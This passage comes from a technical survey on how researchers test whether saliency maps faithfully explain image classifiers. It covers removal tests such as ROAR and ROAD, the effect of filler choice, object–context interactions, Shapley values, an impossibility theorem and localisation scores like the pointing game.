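Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so "removing" a region means painting over it, which produces an image unlike any the model saw in training. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that if an oval patch of a picture is restored to a plain canvas, a classifier may label it "balloon". They used a blurred canvas for their insertion test because it has fewer sharp edges. For their deletion test they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often identify what a small blurred patch contained.

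Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the filler distorts a model's predictions. They blacked out 16×16 patches in ImageNet photographs and tested a ResNet-50 on the altered images. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble a picture full of black squares. Predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions were unrelated to what the photograph showed.

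A removal test can't separate good maps from bad ones if the prediction fails no matter which patches are blacked out. Jain and colleagues showed this by testing a ResNet with four sets of LIME explanations. One set came from that ResNet, one from a ResNet trained from a different random start and one from a vision transformer, while the fourth was random. Blacking out the top regions changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate for all four. LIME also hides parts of the image to compute its maps, so the filler affects the explanation as well as the test. When the researchers tried eight filler colours, the ResNet's top regions agreed across colours barely more than random explanations would.

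### Retraining on the damaged images

One way to fix this is to train a model on images that contain the filler. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the missing pixels probably contained information that the rest of the image did not.

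A ResNet-50 was 76.7% accurate on intact ImageNet photographs and 0.5% accurate after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. Retraining a network on images with the same damage raised accuracy to 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network rather than from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues also tried an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which were related to the label, and deliberately ranked the useless features highest. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. But when they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

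On three photograph datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random order or an edge detector. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. The experiments needed 540 modified datasets, with five networks trained on each. A more serious problem is that ROAR tests these retrained networks instead of the model that produced the maps. If the original classifier used only the snow, a faithful map will lead ROAR to remove the snow, but the new network can learn to recognise the wolf instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the two models differ and that redundant features can hide an effect. They argued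 that removing pixels in several stages would reveal the redundancy, because accuracy would drop sharply once the last copy of the information was gone.

### The shape of the gap

A retrained network can also learn from the gaps that removed pixels leave. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map covers the object. Removing the object leaves a gap on the same side, so the retrained network can still get the answer right, and the map looks worse than it is.

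This matters in practice. The researchers trained a network on nothing but the masks, the patterns showing which pixels a saliency method would remove from photographs in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy for one method, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs. They described the leak with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

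$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

Here $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask and $x'$ is the image after filling. The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure, and the second is the information in the mask. The last term can cancel the second, but only if the mask is hard to work out from the filled image. Filling with a constant colour makes the gaps easy to see, so the last term cancels almost none of the second.

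Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses a filler that is harder to spot. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves a system of linear equations to find all their values at once.

Rong and colleagues tested the filler by ranking eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant colour, the two rankings showed almost no correlation (−0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without). With the new filler, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.58. Retraining also mattered little with the new filler, as the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the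 other. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original model, which takes about half a minute per method instead of an hour. The two orders still disagreed somewhat, but the researchers thought part of the disagreement might be legitimate, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being good at finding the most important ones.

ROAD did not eliminate every effect of the mask's shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) compared two ways of removing half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs. After ROAR retraining, accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Because ROAR treats lower accuracy as evidence of a better explanation, it would rate the rectangle far higher, even though neither pattern depends on a model.

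They also blurred real saliency maps before running the tests. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81. This doesn't necessarily count against the tests, because blurring can also average out noise and so rank the regions better. Noise averaging can't explain the results for the rectangles, however. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the masks accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy among the methods. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels, so the shape of their maps may explain part of those two methods' success.

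Song and colleagues proved that a saliency map can get a better ROAR score by no longer depending on the model. For example, an image might have two pixels, with the label equal to the value of the first. One saliency method ranks either pixel highest, depending on the model, while another always ranks the first pixel highest. With the second method, removing the top-ranked pixel always deletes the information that determines the label, but with the first it only sometimes does. The second method therefore scores better, although its maps are identical for every model and would fail any sanity check.

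### Dropping patches from a transformer

Vision transformers can be tested without filler, because each patch carries a tag for its position and an experimenter can leave some patches out. Jain and colleagues found that a small transformer usually kept its original prediction even when they dropped large parts of the image. When the prediction did change, it tended to move to a related class. In one example, the transformer's prediction changed from flatworm to sea slug, while the ResNet, given blacked-out versions of the same picture, predicted a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle and a cliff dwelling.

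The test could now distinguish between explanations. The transformer's predictions changed fastest when the regions dropped were the ones LIME ranked highest for that same transformer. Maps from an identical transformer trained from a different random start were the next most effective, while the ResNet's maps and random maps had little effect. This comes closer than a sanity check to comparing two working models, although two transformers with the same design and training data probably rely on similar features.

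Training the ResNet on images with half of their patches blacked out also made its four sets of explanations distinguishable, but it meant testing a new ResNet. Dropping patches needs no retraining, but it is an imperfect form of removal because the transformer was trained only on complete images. It also doesn't work with an ordinary convolutional network.

### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

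In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen show how much the choice of removal method can matter. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a transformer that processes each scan as a series of slices on 792 samples, and computed the scores on 116 held-out test samples.

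They compared seven saliency methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only the attention weights, so each gives one map for all three classes. The other five use the gradient of a class score, so each gives a separate map for each class. They are Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and three methods that weight attention by gradients: Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout.

For the class-specific methods, the researchers removed patches in four ways. Black and white fillers used values far outside the range of the test scans. A third filler used the lowest value in each scan. Attention masking blocked the chosen patches inside the transformer's attention calculation, which has much the same effect as dropping them. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

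| Order of removal | Black | Scan's lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black filler, Grad-CAM scores about the same as a random order (0.347 against 0.355), and their confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 and the random order 0.512, so most of the change is in the random order's score. The scores are averages over three classes, so a model whose output didn't depend on the image would score about 0.333. All the scores in the black column are close to that, which suggests that a few black patches anywhere in the image were enough to remove the model's confidence.

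Poolpol and colleagues concluded that fixed fillers make the methods look similar to random removal. Their results clearly support this only for black filler. White filler separates Grad-CAM from random order by 0.077, and the scan's lowest value separates them by 0.153, almost as much as attention masking does, possibly because that value already occurs in the scan and so is not new to the model. They also stressed that the ranking of methods depends on the filler, but Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout came first and second, or tied, in every column, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error.

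The researchers also warn about comparing class-specific maps with class-agnostic ones. A map made for "malignant" has an advantage in a test that tracks the probability of "malignant". To make the comparison fairer, they averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. In the deletion test with attention masking, averaging worsened Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475, not clearly better than the random order's 0.512. Gradient Attention Rollout's score went from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with Last-layer Attention (0.407) and Attention Rollout (0.413), while Grad-SAM's score hardly changed.

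The best class-specific methods therefore seem to lead partly because they are given the class to explain. How much this contributes is uncertain, because the averaged versions also used absolute gradients, whereas the originals discarded negative values. The researchers did not present the averaged versions as the best possible class-agnostic maps.

The study covers one task and one network, which was right only 57% of the time. A map can be faithful to a bad model, so low accuracy doesn't invalidate the scores, but the ranking of methods might differ for a better model. The scans also show that the maps' appearance is a poor guide to their faithfulness. For a malignant case, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, even though their average scores differed a good deal.

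### Do the scores agree with one another?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods from psychological testing to check the scores themselves. A personality test is of little use if each examiner who gives it reaches a different result. In their version, each image is an examiner that ranks the saliency methods, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the images agree:

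$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so a value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The researchers tested one small network on the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, using four saliency methods and an edge detector as a dummy. The highest alpha for any score was 0.48, partly because the dummy tended to get a similar rank on every image. Without the dummy, alpha was 0.37, and it fell to 0.13 when they replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour.

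The overall ranking of methods also changed with the filler and the order of removal. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked best with one filler and SHAP with the other. When the least important pixels were removed first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector and a method related to LRP came out on top. An edge detector gives its lowest scores to flat areas such as sky, and painting over those with the average colour removes little that a classifier could use. An edge detector can therefore do well on this test without access to the model.

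Rankings may agree poorly between images even if the metric is reliable, because one saliency method may really be more faithful on frogs and another on ships. But that can't explain why the ranking changes with the filler when the model, images and maps stay the same. Tomsett and colleagues cautioned that their figures applied to one network and showed only that such scores can be unreliable. They advised developers to use several metrics.

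Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found little other research on the reliability of the metrics, and adapted two of the checks for scores based on mosaics of photographs. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) introduced Meta-Rank, a benchmark that evaluates saliency methods in several settings. This makes the result depend less on any one arbitrary choice, but it can't correct a bias that all the settings share, such as an advantage for compact maps. Some benchmarks still rely on one score for faithfulness, such as *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which uses insertion for all eight of its datasets.

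### What a removal score can establish

If hiding the snow in an image lowers the model's score for "wolf" much more than hiding other regions of the same size and shape, and this holds for several fillers, then the snow mattered to the prediction for that image. Without those comparison regions, a deletion score of 0.35 might mean that the map is faithful or that any black patch would confuse the model.

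If hiding the snow changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the map may be wrong or the model may have relied on the animal instead. A good score also doesn't show that the map is complete, or that another map wouldn't do better. ROAR can't be used on a single image, since it measures a retrained network's accuracy over a whole test set.

A removal score averaged over many images can show that a method's maps rank regions better than chance for a given model, dataset and way of removing regions. This helps in choosing between methods on the same model, provided that the better method still leads when the filler changes and also beats dummy methods whose maps are equally smooth. The average is weak evidence that the map for the next image will be faithful, because the rankings of methods agreed poorly from image to image in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment. It also treats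 each region's importance as fixed, although the effect of hiding the snow can depend on whether the wolf is still visible.

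## What happens to removal tests when object and context interact?

A removal test ranks regions one at a time, which works best when each region adds a fixed amount to the class score regardless of what else is visible. This isn't true of joint dependencies, where hiding either region ruins the prediction, or of substitute dependencies, where hiding only one changes nothing. In both cases, the test gives every ranking of the two regions the same score.

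### A worked example with two regions

Suppose an image has two regions, the object and the context. The variable $o$ is 1 when the object is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and $c$ works the same way for the context. The table shows how four invented models score the image as an experimenter deletes or inserts the regions in each order.

| Model | Delete object first | Delete context first | Insert object first | Insert context first |
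|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, $0.6o + 0.4c$ | 1, 0.4, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0, 0.4, 1 |
| Joint, $o \times c$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Substitute, $\max(o, c)$ | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Object only, $o$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

For the additive model, removing the object first gives an area under the deletion curve of 0.45, and removing the context first gives 0.55. Lower is better, so the map that ranks the object first correctly gets the better score. For the joint model the area is 0.25 in either order, and for the substitute model it is 0.75 in either order.

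The ties are reasonable, since neither region matters more in these two models. But 0.25 looks like an excellent deletion score and 0.75 looks like a poor one, even though the maps may be identical. The difference comes entirely from the model, so comparing deletion scores between two classifiers is weak evidence of whose maps are more faithful. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, noted a related bias in which deletion favours models that use few features, however faithful the explanation is. Ties also shrink the differences between saliency methods in a dataset average, because each tied image adds the same amount to every method's total.

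Reporting insertion as well as deletion helps to identify how the model combines object and context. Suppose the only map available ranks the object first. Deletion gives 0.25 for both the joint model and the object-only model, so it can't show whether the context is needed. Insertion gives 0.25 for the joint model and 0.75 for the object-only model. The substitute model scores 0.75 on both tests. A model that used only the context would score 0.75 on deletion and 0.25 on insertion, and it is the only one of these models for which the map is wrong. However, a map that ranked the context first would get the same pair of scores on the joint model, and also on the substitute model, so the two tests together still can't distinguish the maps for either model.

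The pair of tests works this well because two regions give only four possible images (both regions, neither, and each one alone), and deletion and insertion along one ranking cover all four. Ten regions give 1,024 possible images, and the two tests cover only 20 of them. On a real photograph, the two scores therefore give only weak evidence of how the regions combine.

### Why one map can describe opposite models

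Shapley values run into the same problem. For two regions, a region's Shapley value is half its effect when it appears alone plus half its effect when the other region is already visible, as Martin and Haufe (2026) write it in *cc-Shapley*. With $f(o, c)$ as the class score, the object's value is

$$\phi_o = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\big]$$

In the joint model, the object has no effect alone and an effect of 1 when the context is visible, so its value is 0.5. In the substitute model, the object has an effect of 1 alone and none when the context is visible, so its value is also 0.5. The context gets 0.5 in both models too. A map that assigns 0.5 to each region can therefore mean that the classifier needs both regions or only one.

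To see what the map leaves out, write the score as $b_0 + b_1 o + b_2 c + b_3 oc$. Any function of two on/off regions has this form. The last coefficient is the interaction:

$$b_3 = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction is 0 for the additive model, 1 for the joint model and −1 for the substitute model. The Shapley value gives each region its own coefficient plus half of the interaction, so each region gets $0 + \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$ in the joint model and $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$ in the substitute model.

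Other additive methods can't avoid this if they are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the scores of the full image and the baseline. The two regions are interchangeable in both models, so any complete method that treats interchangeable regions alike must give each of them 0.5. Occlusion is not complete, and it does distinguish the models. Hiding one region at a time gives both regions an attribution of 1 in the joint model and 0 in the substitute model, but it would also give both regions 0 in a model that ignored the image.

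Substitutes can also make a ranking unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. In its simulations with two features of equal effect, the order flipped close to half the time. If a racket and a tennis court are equally good evidence, a map may rank the racket first mostly by chance.

### The impossibility theorem

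*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

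The theorem concerns a person who wants to know how the model's output would respond if one feature changed by up to some amount $\delta$. For example, they may ask whether an X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark. They look at the attribution and choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output stays flat" and "the output rises". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that

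$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A person who tossed a coin without looking at the attribution would do equally well.

A model with one feature shows why. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at the current value minus the score at the baseline, which doesn't determine the slope at the current value. The score might rise by 1 and level off well before the current value, giving an attribution of 1 where the slope is zero. It could also be changing steeply at the current value but equal the baseline score there, giving an attribution of 0. The proof extends this to many features by showing that, for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both.

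The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously and that some of the baseline's values lie outside the range of changes the person asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. The two-region example loses information in a similar way, but the theorem does not cover it because its regions are either on or off. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values.

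The theorem is also about the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained models. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested 20 examples per network. On the three image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether making a pixel brighter or darker would raise the output and at predicting whether the pixel mattered much. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on images. Since the theorem doesn't cover those three methods, completeness and linearity can't be the whole explanation. The test changed single pixels, whereas people usually look at regions of a saliency map.

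Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. In one of their calculations, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90% of models that react to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, if the output can't change faster than the pixels do. A removal test also queries the model directly, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning something from it, but the test makes only a few queries per image.

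Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) partly answered such negative results in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the model could otherwise have made on a random sample. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. Gradients are informative if they can't change abruptly from one input to the next. Someone who already knows that the model is simple can therefore learn something from attributions. The definition is weak, though, since ruling out one pattern may not answer that person's question. The proofs also cover only tabular data, and Günther and colleagues left image classifiers to future work.

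### Scoring pairs and groups

An obvious remedy is to report the interaction as well. With more than two regions, the interaction between regions $i$ and $j$ depends on which others are visible, so it needs averaging. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) credits the definition to Grabisch and Roubens, who published it in 1999. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, then

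$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

With two regions, the interaction score is $b_3$. These scores no longer add up to the model's output. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), later versions restored that property in different ways, so two of them can divide the same prediction differently. *TT-FSI* (2026) uses a version whose scores best approximate the model. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every set of regions, which for a 7×7 grid means about 560 trillion images. The result would also be hard to read, because 49 patches form 1,176 pairs.

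A negative interaction can mean either conflict or redundancy, which is how *MultiSHAP* (2025) interprets it for pairs of an image patch and a word. Suppose the object alone scores 0.5, the context alone scores 0.5, and the two together score 0. The interaction is −1, the same as for the substitute model, although here the regions conflict. Xiao and colleagues included this case when they sorted predictions on ImageNet-9. A model can correctly classify the object on a random background and the background alone, but misclassify the full photograph. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) therefore scores redundancy separately. Its score is high when either feature alone is nearly enough and the two together do about as well as the stronger one.

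The measured interaction also depends on whether the output is a raw score or a probability. Suppose the object and the context each add 3 to a classifier's raw score, with no interaction, and a logistic function turns the total into a probability. If the raw score without either region is −5, the probabilities are 0.01 for neither region, 0.12 for one and 0.73 for both. The interaction is then about +0.5, which looks like a joint dependency. If the raw score without either region is −1, the same model gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.88 and 0.99, and the interaction is about −0.5, which looks like a substitute dependency.

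Another remedy is to give scores to groups of regions. You and colleagues measured how badly a set of attributions predicts the effect of inserting regions, adding up the errors over every possible set. In the joint model, with attributions $a$ for the object and $b$ for the context, the total error is

$$|a| + |b| + |1 - a - b| \geq 1$$

For the joint model, attributions of 0.5 to the object and 0.5 to the context give the minimum error of 1, but so do 1 and 0, and even 0 and 0. The minimum error for the substitute model is also 1. Adding a separate score for the pair reduces the error to zero for both models. The scores for object, context and pair are then 0, 0 and 1 in the joint model, and 1, 1 and −1 in the substitute model.

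You et al. proved a lower bound on the error for larger cases, in which the output is a sum of two products that share some features. The bound rose steeply as they added features, but the exponential curve they report was fitted to computed values, not proved. They also proved that if the output is a sum of $m$ products, $m$ groups of features are enough for zero error. Their theorems apply to networks that predict by adding up the contributions of groups, not to maps made afterwards for an ordinary classifier.

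They then built such a network, which runs an existing classifier on up to 20 groups of patches and takes a weighted sum of the outputs. On photographs from ImageNet-S, the network was wrong 26.7% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the original classifier. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of interactions. If one group contains both the racket and the court, a high score for the group doesn't show whether the classifier needs both or only one.

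### Smallest regions that keep a prediction

Some methods look for sets of regions instead of assigning scores. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a set of pixels sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything else is masked, and necessary if the prediction changes when only that set is masked. In both cases they look for the smallest such set.

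These definitions distinguish the two logics. In the joint model, the only sufficient set is the object and context together, while each region is necessary by itself. In the substitute model, each region is sufficient by itself, and the only necessary set is the two together. Kelly and Chockler also define a complete explanation as the smallest set that is both sufficient and necessary. In both models, this set is the object and context together, so showing which logic a model uses requires reporting the sufficient and necessary sets separately.

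Kelly and Chockler's program ranks the pixels, then adds them to a blank image and removes them from the original in the same order, checking both images at each step. Across three classifiers and three datasets, the sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average. In one photograph, a ResNet-50 predicted "washbasin" with 0.6 confidence, but the sufficient set kept that prediction with only 0.04 confidence. When Kelly and Chockler masked a larger, complete set, the classifier labelled the rest of the picture "toilet seat", which suggests that the bathroom itself provided some evidence. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) also warns that sufficient sets can have very low confidence. Researchers still find them useful, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses sufficient and complete sets to produce altered medical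 images.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, set a stricter standard, requiring a set of patches to keep at least 90% of the classifier's confidence on the full image when the rest was blurred. They searched 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 49 patches, and found an average of 7 to 13 minimal sets per photograph, depending on the classifier. Each set contained about six to nine patches. The sets can overlap, and all of their patches may lie on the object, so finding several sufficient sets does not by itself establish a substitute dependency between object and context.

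The classifiers also differed in how well they kept their confidence when a set lost some of its patches. For a ResNet-50, an average of 297 smaller subsets per photograph kept at least half of the confidence, compared with 7,268 for a transformer called Swin-T. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the ResNet depends more on the patches in a set jointly, while in the transformer their contributions add up more gradually. Removal tests can probably rank individual patches better on models like the transformer.

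### Blank backgrounds and real ones

Deletion curves, Shapley values and interactions all require $f(1,0)$, the score for the object without its context. To measure it, the experimenter has to replace the context with something, usually a blank field. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on images of animals against flat grey, so a drop in score caused by the unfamiliar image can look like a joint dependency. Suppose the additive model's score halves whenever part of the image is blank, only because such images are unfamiliar. The object alone then scores 0.3 and the context alone scores 0.2, so the interaction is measured as +0.5 instead of 0. The black filler that Poolpol and colleagues tried on breast scans could mislead in the same way, by making almost every part of a scan look necessary.

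In a related result, Günther and colleagues proved that if two features always have the same value in the data, SHAP still depends on how the model treats unequal values, so two models can agree on all real data and have different attributions. If every husky in a dataset stands in snow, the attributions depend on what the classifier would do with a husky somewhere else. A developer may want to know that, but the classifier's output can differ between a husky on a grey background and a husky on a beach.

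Blanking the background tests whether the object alone is enough for the prediction, while swapping in another real background tests whether the prediction holds in different surroundings. A drop in the score after a swap doesn't mean that the model needed the original context, because the new background can add evidence for another class as well as remove evidence for the right one. For example, a classifier that recognises a racket without a court might still change its answer if the racket is lying in a kitchen.

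The choice of replacement background can change which model seems to depend more on context. In the ImageNet-9 results from Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, replacing a background from the object's own class with black lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the standard ResNet-50 and 4.4 points for the vision transformer. Replacing it with a background from a random class lowered accuracy by 5.8 and 5.6 points, respectively. By the first comparison, the transformer depends on context about three times as much as the ResNet, but by the second, the two are almost equal.

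Using both methods on the same image helps narrow down why the score falls. If it falls on a blank field but holds up on several unrelated backgrounds, the blank field probably caused the drop. If it falls on all of them but recovers on a new background from the object's own class, the model probably needs that kind of context. If it doesn't recover even there, cutting out the object may have damaged it, or the model may need some detail of the original scene. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow a similar check, because they let the experimenter mask with other images and require a sufficient set to keep the prediction on every one of them. However, their experiments masked only with a constant value.

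Swapping the context usually changes the lighting, scenery and other objects all at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. It can also change the correct label. A person cut out from a motorbike scene and pasted onto a pavement is no longer a rider, so a model that stops predicting "rider" hasn't made a mistake.

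## Is a map that highlights the object a faithful one?

A localisation score compares a saliency map with an outline of the object, usually drawn by a person. It doesn't change the model or the image, so it needs no filler, retraining or random weights. But a map gets a perfect score only if it stays on the object, and a faithful map of a model that relies on context will highlight areas outside it.

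### Three localisation scores

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game. A map for a given class scores a hit if its highest point falls on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. The final score is the percentage of hits in each class, averaged over the classes.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. The experimenter keeps the pixels whose attribution exceeds a threshold, which gives a region $B$, and compares it with the object's region $M$:

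$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}$$

The third score is the share of the attribution that lies on the object. If $a_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, and $m_p$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the share is

$$V_O = \frac{\sum_p a_p m_p}{\sum_p a_p}$$

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) calls this relevance mass accuracy. Other researchers call it the energy-based pointing game.

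A map can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. Suppose a dog fills 40% of a photograph and a map marks only its head, which is 4% of the photograph. The map scores a hit and an attribution share of 100%, but its IoU is only 10%. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same conflict on photographs in which the objects filled 44% of the image on average. Its method put a median of 78% of the attribution on the object, compared with 65% for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. But the method's IoU was 26%, compared with 43% for Grad-CAM++, whose maps were more spread out.

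Chance performance can be high. On one photograph collection, Zhang, Lin and colleagues scored 69.5% by always pointing at the centre of the image, slightly more than the 68.1% LRP scored on one of their networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a random point fell inside the box around the object 61% of the time. For the attribution share, chance is the fraction of the image that the object fills. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues divide the share by this fraction and call the result lift. On brain scans, their method put only 4.8% of the attribution on the tumour, but because the tumours were small, its median lift was 2.3.

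A map's coarseness can also raise or lower its score. Quantus, a software toolkit for these tests, counts a hit if any pixel tied for the highest attribution is on the object, so a completely flat map would always score a hit. When *Playing the network backward* chose one of the tied pixels at random, LIME and a version of SHAP lost most of their advantage. But coarse maps do badly on small objects. Pituitary tumours filled less than one cell of the 8×8 grid in the last layer of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' network, and the highest point of the Grad-CAM++ map fell on the tumour in only 0.7% of those scans.

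### The hidden premise

Arras and colleagues note that localisation scores assume the model decides from the object alone, which nobody can guarantee for real photographs. The wolf classifier shows what happens when the assumption is false:

| | Map highlights the wolf | Map highlights the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the wolf | Faithful, high score | Unfaithful, low score |
| Classifier uses the snow | Unfaithful, high score | Faithful, low score |

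The scores are the same in both rows because the formulas use the map and the outline but not the model. The scores can also mislead when a classifier depends on two objects jointly. If it needs both the rider and the motorbike, a map that divides its attribution evenly between them puts only half on the rider.

In the original pointing game study, Zhang, Lin and colleagues described two typical failures, in which the map for "sink" highlighted a faucet and the map for "skis" highlighted ski poles. They blamed these failures on the objects often appearing together. But when their map for "father" concentrated on a child, they took it as a sign of what the classifier had learned. A classifier could also learn to treat a faucet as evidence of a sink because the two often appear together, and then the map would be faithful. Highlighting the faucet is a failure if the goal is to find sinks, which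 was one of their aims, but it doesn't show that the map is unfaithful.

Medical scans raise the same problem. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method had a median lift of 4.2 on meningiomas and 1.7 on gliomas, although the two kinds of tumour filled similar areas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling there. The researchers suggest that the classifier may use those changes outside the outlined tumour, in which case a faithful map would score lower. This is plausible, but the lift could also be lower because the maps for gliomas are worse.

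Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether better localisation brings better faithfulness scores in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify brain tumours in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and another with an added penalty when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan didn't match the original scan's map, flipped or cropped in the same way. With the penalty, pointing game accuracy rose from 27% to 36%, and the attribution share on the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third removal score stayed at 0.57. Removal scores are hard to compare between classifiers, so these results don't prove that faithfulness was unchanged, but they give no reason to treat the localisation gain as a faithfulness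 gain.

Their dataset also has a known bias. Earlier research had shown that tumour type can be predicted from other parts of these scans, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. Both networks were more than 94% accurate on pituitary tumours, yet only 3% and 5% of the attribution fell on the tumours. A map that largely avoids the tumour might therefore be faithful.

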